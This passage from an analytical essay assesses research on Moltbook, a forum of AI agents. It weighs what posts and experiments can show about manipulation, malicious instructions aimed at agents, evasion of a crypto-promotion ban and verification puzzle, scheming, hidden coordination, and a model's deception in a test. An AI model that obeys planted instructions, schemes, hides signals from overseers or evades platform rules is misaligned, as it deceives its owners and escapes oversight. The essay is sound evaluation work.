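*When Agents Talk*, a study by 10a Labs, is the most detailed measurement of manipulation and other risks in the posts. A language model classified 228,684 posts from January 28 to February 13 and labelled 41,793 of them (18.28%) as harmful. It sorted nearly all of the harmful posts into three categories.

| Category | What it covers | Posts | Share of all posts |
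|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Harassment, insults, hate speech | 8,453 | 3.7% |
| Manipulative | Pressure, false authority, fear appeals, "love-bombing" | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious | Scams, theft of credentials, harmful commands | 3,378 | 1.48% |

Experts reviewed about 400 posts from these categories and the benign one. They also used the difficult cases to improve the classifier's instructions, so the classifier seems to have been built and tested with the same posts. The study calls the results reliable for every category except manipulation, but gives no error rate.

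That exception matters because about 70% of the harmful posts are in the manipulative category. According to the study, this category may include too much. An effusive welcome to a new agent could count as love-bombing, although Moltbook's instructions encourage agents to be friendly. The 18.28% is therefore a rough estimate. Nobody ran the same classifier on Reddit to get a human baseline, so the figure can't show that agents manipulate more than people do.

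The malicious category is more dependable because a cybersecurity expert also reviewed its posts. Some of these posts urged agents to install untrusted software, hand over keys or send their traffic through someone else's server. But the category also includes non-technical posts. Its second-largest group, with 5.36% of the posts, consists of predictions that civilisation will collapse, all from two accounts.

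There is good evidence that malicious instructions were present on the forum. It is unknown whether any agent obeyed them, because the study measured only exposure. Finding out would require logs of what agents did after reading the posts.

Zerhoudi and colleagues used very similar categories and got much higher figures. In their corpus of about 2.5 million posts and comments, 27.6% were toxic, manipulative or malicious. The malicious share alone was 7.2%, nearly five times the share in *When Agents Talk*. Their corpus also included comments, which may explain part of the difference, and the method probably explains some of it too.

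Two human experts labelled 44,376 posts, which were then converted into embeddings. For each label, the method calculated 20 typical points among those embeddings, then gave every other post or comment the label of the nearest point. Rare labels therefore had as many reference points as common ones, which could lead the method to assign them too often. Embeddings also capture the subject of a text better than its purpose, so a warning about a scam may have an embedding close to that of the scam itself. Nearly half of all items about economics were labelled malicious, and only 0.22% of those about politics were labelled safe. Some of these labels may reflect the subject more than any harmful intent.

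### Harmful posts left standing

Many of the harmful items stayed on the forum long enough for crawlers to collect them, and agents did little to mark them as harmful. The ten accounts that Zerhoudi and colleagues identified as having the most toxic, manipulative or malicious items had received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Even if many of the labels are wrong, disapproval was extremely rare.

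A lack of downvotes doesn't mean that agents approved of a comment, because agents mostly did not vote on comments at all. Only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments had any downvotes, and 97.3% had no upvotes. The records also can't show what share of harmful posts Moltbook removed, because posts deleted before the crawl are missing. Calculating that share would require the platform's moderation log.

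Posts about attacks show that attacks were a subject on the forum, but only records from the supposed targets could show whether anyone carried them out. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 587 security-related entries, some of which presented an attack as if it were happening live. A language model can invent such an account, including any program output it includes. In another group of 15 entries, the same tool kept failing because the user had left out a required setting.

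### A few accounts behind most identity claims

A few agents can produce many harmful or alarming posts. *When Agents Talk* describes two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, that published 7,179 posts on January 31. One of them posted 4,999 times in a single minute. More than 5,000 of their posts repeated a slogan that included "No more humans".

If all 7,179 of their posts counted as harmful, these two accounts wrote 17% of the harmful posts in the study, though they were about 0.005% of its agents. Without them, the harmful share of all posts would fall from 18.28% to 15.6%. According to the study, one person may have controlled both accounts. If so, thousands of calls for an end to humans came from one person's decision to run a script.

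*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* found a similar concentration in a subtler kind of post. The study asked whether news about AI leads agents to present themselves as a group with common interests. It covered two weeks in April and May 2026, and counted a post as a strong identity claim if the author identified with AI agents as a class and met at least two further conditions:

- The post claims that agents share a situation or a fate.
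- It sets agents apart from others, such as people or AI companies.
- It makes a claim about what threatens agents, what others owe them or what they are obliged to do.

Such claims appeared in 11.9% of posts about court rulings and regulation, compared with 3.0% of posts unrelated to news events. A test that treated every post as independent gave a p-value of 0.0001, which would normally be strong evidence that legal news makes agents speak as a group.

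But only 26 of the 227 authors in the sample wrote all 78 strong claims. Two wrote 44% of them, and five wrote 62%. One author wrote 46% of the claims about legal news. When the study treated posts by the same author as related, the p-value rose to 0.21. In its preferred model, which adjusts for features of the post and its author, the p-value was 0.11. Neither is significant at the usual 5% level. The claims were about as concentrated as if nine authors had written equal numbers of them, so the sample is much too small to support a conclusion about agents in general.

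The study names the prolific authors after "frame entrepreneurs", a term from social movement research for the few people who persuade others to see an event as a common cause. It acknowledges that a prompt or a model's training could produce the same posts. There is also little evidence that these authors attracted an audience. Posts about news events received 27 to 60% more comments than others, but a strong identity claim made no further difference.

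The labels are a weakness here too. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 labelled the posts, and Claude Sonnet then checked a sample of 100, half of which Qwen had marked as strong claims. Claude gave the same label to only 19 of those 50 and marked none of the other 50 as strong claims. At that rate, only about 30 of all 78 claims would remain. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.37. No human labelled a comparison set, and both models may have learned similar ways of reading posts about AI.

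The study supports the claim that a few accounts repeatedly presented agents as a group. A claim that agents are developing a common identity would need evidence from many independent owners, including the instructions they gave their agents.

### Responses to the platform's rules

The records partly support claims about how deployed agents respond to rules. For example, after Moltbook capped what new agents could do on their first day, their total activity fell sharply, though they posted almost as much as before. But hard limits reveal little about alignment, and rules that the server does not enforce are a better test. If a server rejects an agent's 21st comment, the agent publishes 20 comments whether or not it would have respected the limit.

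Moltbook's ban on promoting cryptocurrency in "general" seems to have been such a rule. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that crypto posts had fallen to 15.1% of posts there in the week before February 25. The next week, after the platform introduced its verification puzzle and loosened its advice on following other agents, the share rose to 53.1%. The researchers suggest that agents promoting cryptocurrency got around the puzzle or took advantage of the looser advice.

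Many of the posts that make disobedience look widespread may have come from scripts that never read the rules. Some agents may have been using an old copy of the instruction file, and the owners of others may have told them to promote a token. An agent in that last group would have followed its owner's orders over the platform's rules. Whether that counts as misalignment depends on whose intentions the agent is supposed to serve.

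To separate these cases, researchers would need a log of the rules and instructions in each agent's context when it posted, and a comparison group under the old rules. Without those, the records show that behaviour on the forum changed when the rules did, but not how reliably the models follow rules.

### Training a model on forum text

Forum text might also affect the alignment of later models, because AI companies train their models on text from the web. To test this, Brach and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with about 14 billion parameters, on the titles and texts of their 232,000 forum posts, at three levels of intensity. They then did the same with an equal number of Reddit posts.

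The first test, TruthfulQA, measures the models' truthfulness with questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The scores below are the percentage of questions for which the model picked the one correct answer. For the alignment scores, the models answered open-ended questions from earlier research on misalignment, and another model, DeepSeek-3.2, rated their answers from 1 to 100.

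| Training | Truthfulness, Moltbook | Truthfulness, Reddit | Alignment, Moltbook | Alignment, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 36.6 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Low | 23.1 | 20.9 | 90.6 | 92.5 |
| Medium | 21.2 | 21.3 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| High | 18.7 | 21.4 | 92.5 | 86.9 |

The comparison with Reddit models greatly weakens this experiment's evidence that text by AI agents is unusually harmful. The most intensive training on Moltbook posts cut truthfulness from 0.366 to 0.187, or by about half, while training on Reddit posts cut it to 0.214. With 817 questions in TruthfulQA, chance could easily produce that gap of 2.7 percentage points. After the lightest training, the Moltbook model was the more truthful of the two.

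Given the control result, the damage seems to come from something both sets of posts share, such as being informal social media text. It may also come from the additional training itself, which could weaken habits the model learned as an assistant. Training a third version on an equal amount of encyclopedia text would help separate these possibilities.

The alignment results are less clear. Brach and colleagues describe a consistent decline after training on Moltbook, but the score fell substantially only at the medium level, where the margin of error was about 15 points. The Reddit model scored lower than the Moltbook model at two of the three levels, so these results are no evidence that agents' text in particular caused the decline.

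The experiment used one model and one source of human posts. The Reddit dataset dates from 2025, so language models may have written some of its posts, which would make the two datasets more alike. Training a finished assistant entirely on forum posts also differs from mixing a small amount of them into the much larger body of text used to build a new model. Brach and colleagues conclude that Moltbook text carries roughly the same average risk as other unfiltered social media text, but they don't rule out rarer risks, such as the spread of leaked credentials. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it concerns the text's effect on another model and doesn't show whether the agents that wrote the text were aligned.

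### Goals, scheming and secret coordination

Text alone can't support claims about what a model is trying to achieve. To identify a goal, researchers would have to run the same agent again under different instructions and see which behaviour persists. They may not need to look inside the model. *Why did my model do that*, another Alignment Forum article, describes investigations that used only models' inputs and outputs. In one case, DeepSeek R1 deceived because it was staying consistent with earlier behaviour that was part of the constructed test. Other models in the study did not show this pattern.

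Someone who saw only the deceptive answer could easily have mistaken it for evidence of a general tendency to lie. The investigators concluded that they could sometimes find a simple, decisive cause, but that this was much harder in complex settings. Moltbook is a complex setting, and outsiders can't repeat an agent's original run.

Scheming means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. A public post about deceiving people is poor evidence of it, since a competent schemer would have little reason to announce its plans. Researchers would need the agent's reasoning and private actions, especially from times when it had reason to think nobody was watching. The reasoning can be misleading too, but if it contained a plan that the agent contradicted in public, that would be much stronger evidence than a post about deception.

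For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by contrast, investigators from the AI-evaluation organisation METR and a colleague from Redwood Research could study both the agents' reasoning and the messages they exchanged during the Hugging Face hacking incident in July. According to METR's proposals in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full inquiry into an agent's misbehaviour would also examine whether particular training had reinforced it and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. No collection of Moltbook posts contains the evidence needed to answer either question.

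Public posts also reveal little about secret coordination. If agents publicly propose a private channel, the records show the proposal but not whether anyone used it. Agents could hide signals in ordinary posts, but similar phrasing is weak evidence of that when nobody knows which accounts run on the same model. The records lack the agents' private messages and logs that would show whether a message from one agent changed what another did.

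Testing agents one at a time would not show whether a group of them is aligned. Lee and colleagues warn that aligning each agent separately does not guarantee an aligned group. They recommend studying unsafe group behaviour in test environments where researchers can vary the agents' autonomy and the rules.

### Consciousness

Agents on Moltbook often write about having experiences. If they are playing a role learned from human writing, they would probably write these posts whether or not they were conscious, so the posts would be little evidence either way (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

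Comment counts also don't establish that agents are drawn to philosophy and identity. *When Agents Talk* suggests that they may be, because discussions of those subjects attracted unusually high engagement. But in its sample of posts with more than 50 comments, posts about consciousness and subjective experience averaged 2,584 comments, while posts about problems with testing API connections averaged about 4,000. Bursts of automated comments could explain both figures.

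Researchers could say which log or experiment they still need to test the other claims, but to test for consciousness they would first need to agree on a sign of it that a model could not have learned to imitate from human writing.

### How often models misbehave

Calculating a rate of misbehaviour requires counts of both incidents and opportunities, and the records contain neither. They leave out an incident if an agent deletes its owner's files and never posts about it, and they leave out the times an agent could have misused a password but didn't. The 1.48% of posts labelled malicious is a share of published text, and one owner with a script can change it in a minute.

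Researchers would also have to measure the rate for a particular model, because an average over unknown models is weak evidence about any one of them. Owners' instructions could also affect the rate more than the model does. Researchers would need a list of the models and versions in use and action logs from a random sample of agents. The share of posts in each category could still help track changes in what agents are likely to read, as long as the classifier stays the same.

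### Why quiet data do not show safety

A forum with few hostile posts would be weak evidence that its agents are aligned. In the numerical example at the start, a month without hostile posts lowers the chance that an agent has a hostile goal only from 0.1% to 0.08%. If agents with hostile goals usually hide them, the chance stays at almost exactly 0.1%.

Brach and colleagues found that two thirds of Moltbook posts were neutral, and that anger was the leading emotion in only 63 posts. They used a different classifier from the one in *When Agents Talk*. They suggest that this tone comes from training that rewards agreeable language. A model could keep that tone while doing something its owner would object to.

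Statisticians have a simple rule for events that nobody has observed. If none occurred in n independent trials, the true rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. But if an event leaves a visible trace only with probability d, the limit becomes

3 / (n · d).

If researchers follow 10,000 agents and see no sign of serious misconduct, the rate is probably below 0.03%, provided every case would show up in public posts. If only one case in a hundred would, the upper limit rises to 3%, or 300 of the agents. Nobody knows what fraction of cases would show up in public posts on Moltbook.

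The rule also applies only to the conditions the researchers observed. An agent writing forum posts rarely has much to gain from deceiving its owner, so one that behaves well there may behave differently with access to a bank account. Many copies of one model may share a fault that appears only in a situation the forum never presents. Collecting more posts would not reveal that fault, so researchers would have to create the situation in a controlled test.

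### Claims and verdicts

The verdicts below apply to the public records of Moltbook and the experiments that researchers have run on them.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agents published text that looks like credentials | The posts and comments | Well supported |
| An agent exposed a working credential | A test at the time of posting, or confirmation from the issuer | Not established |
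| Some posts contain malicious instructions | The posts, with expert review | Well supported |
| Agents obeyed malicious instructions in posts | Logs of what agents did after reading them | Unsupported |
| Harmful posts stayed up with little visible disapproval | Posts and votes at the time of the crawl | Well supported |
| Agents manipulate more than people do | Labels with a known error rate, applied to both groups | Unsupported |
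| Agents change their behaviour when the platform changes its rules | The instructions each agent had, and a group under the old rules | Partly supported |
| Agents are developing a common identity | Similar claims from many independent owners, with their instructions | Unsupported; a few accounts wrote most of the claims |
| Forum text harms later models more than human posts do | Matched training on both, repeated with several models | Unsupported; one experiment found similar harm |
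| A model has hostile goals | Repeated runs under different instructions | Unsupported |
| Agents are scheming | Their reasoning and private actions | Unsupported |
| Agents coordinate in secret | Private messages and logs of their effects | Unsupported |
| Agents are conscious | An agreed sign that a model could not have learned to imitate | Unsupported |
| A model misbehaves at a particular rate | Model names, and full counts of incidents and opportunities | Unsupported |
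| Agents are safe because the forum is quiet | Action logs, and tests in situations with more at stake | Unsupported |
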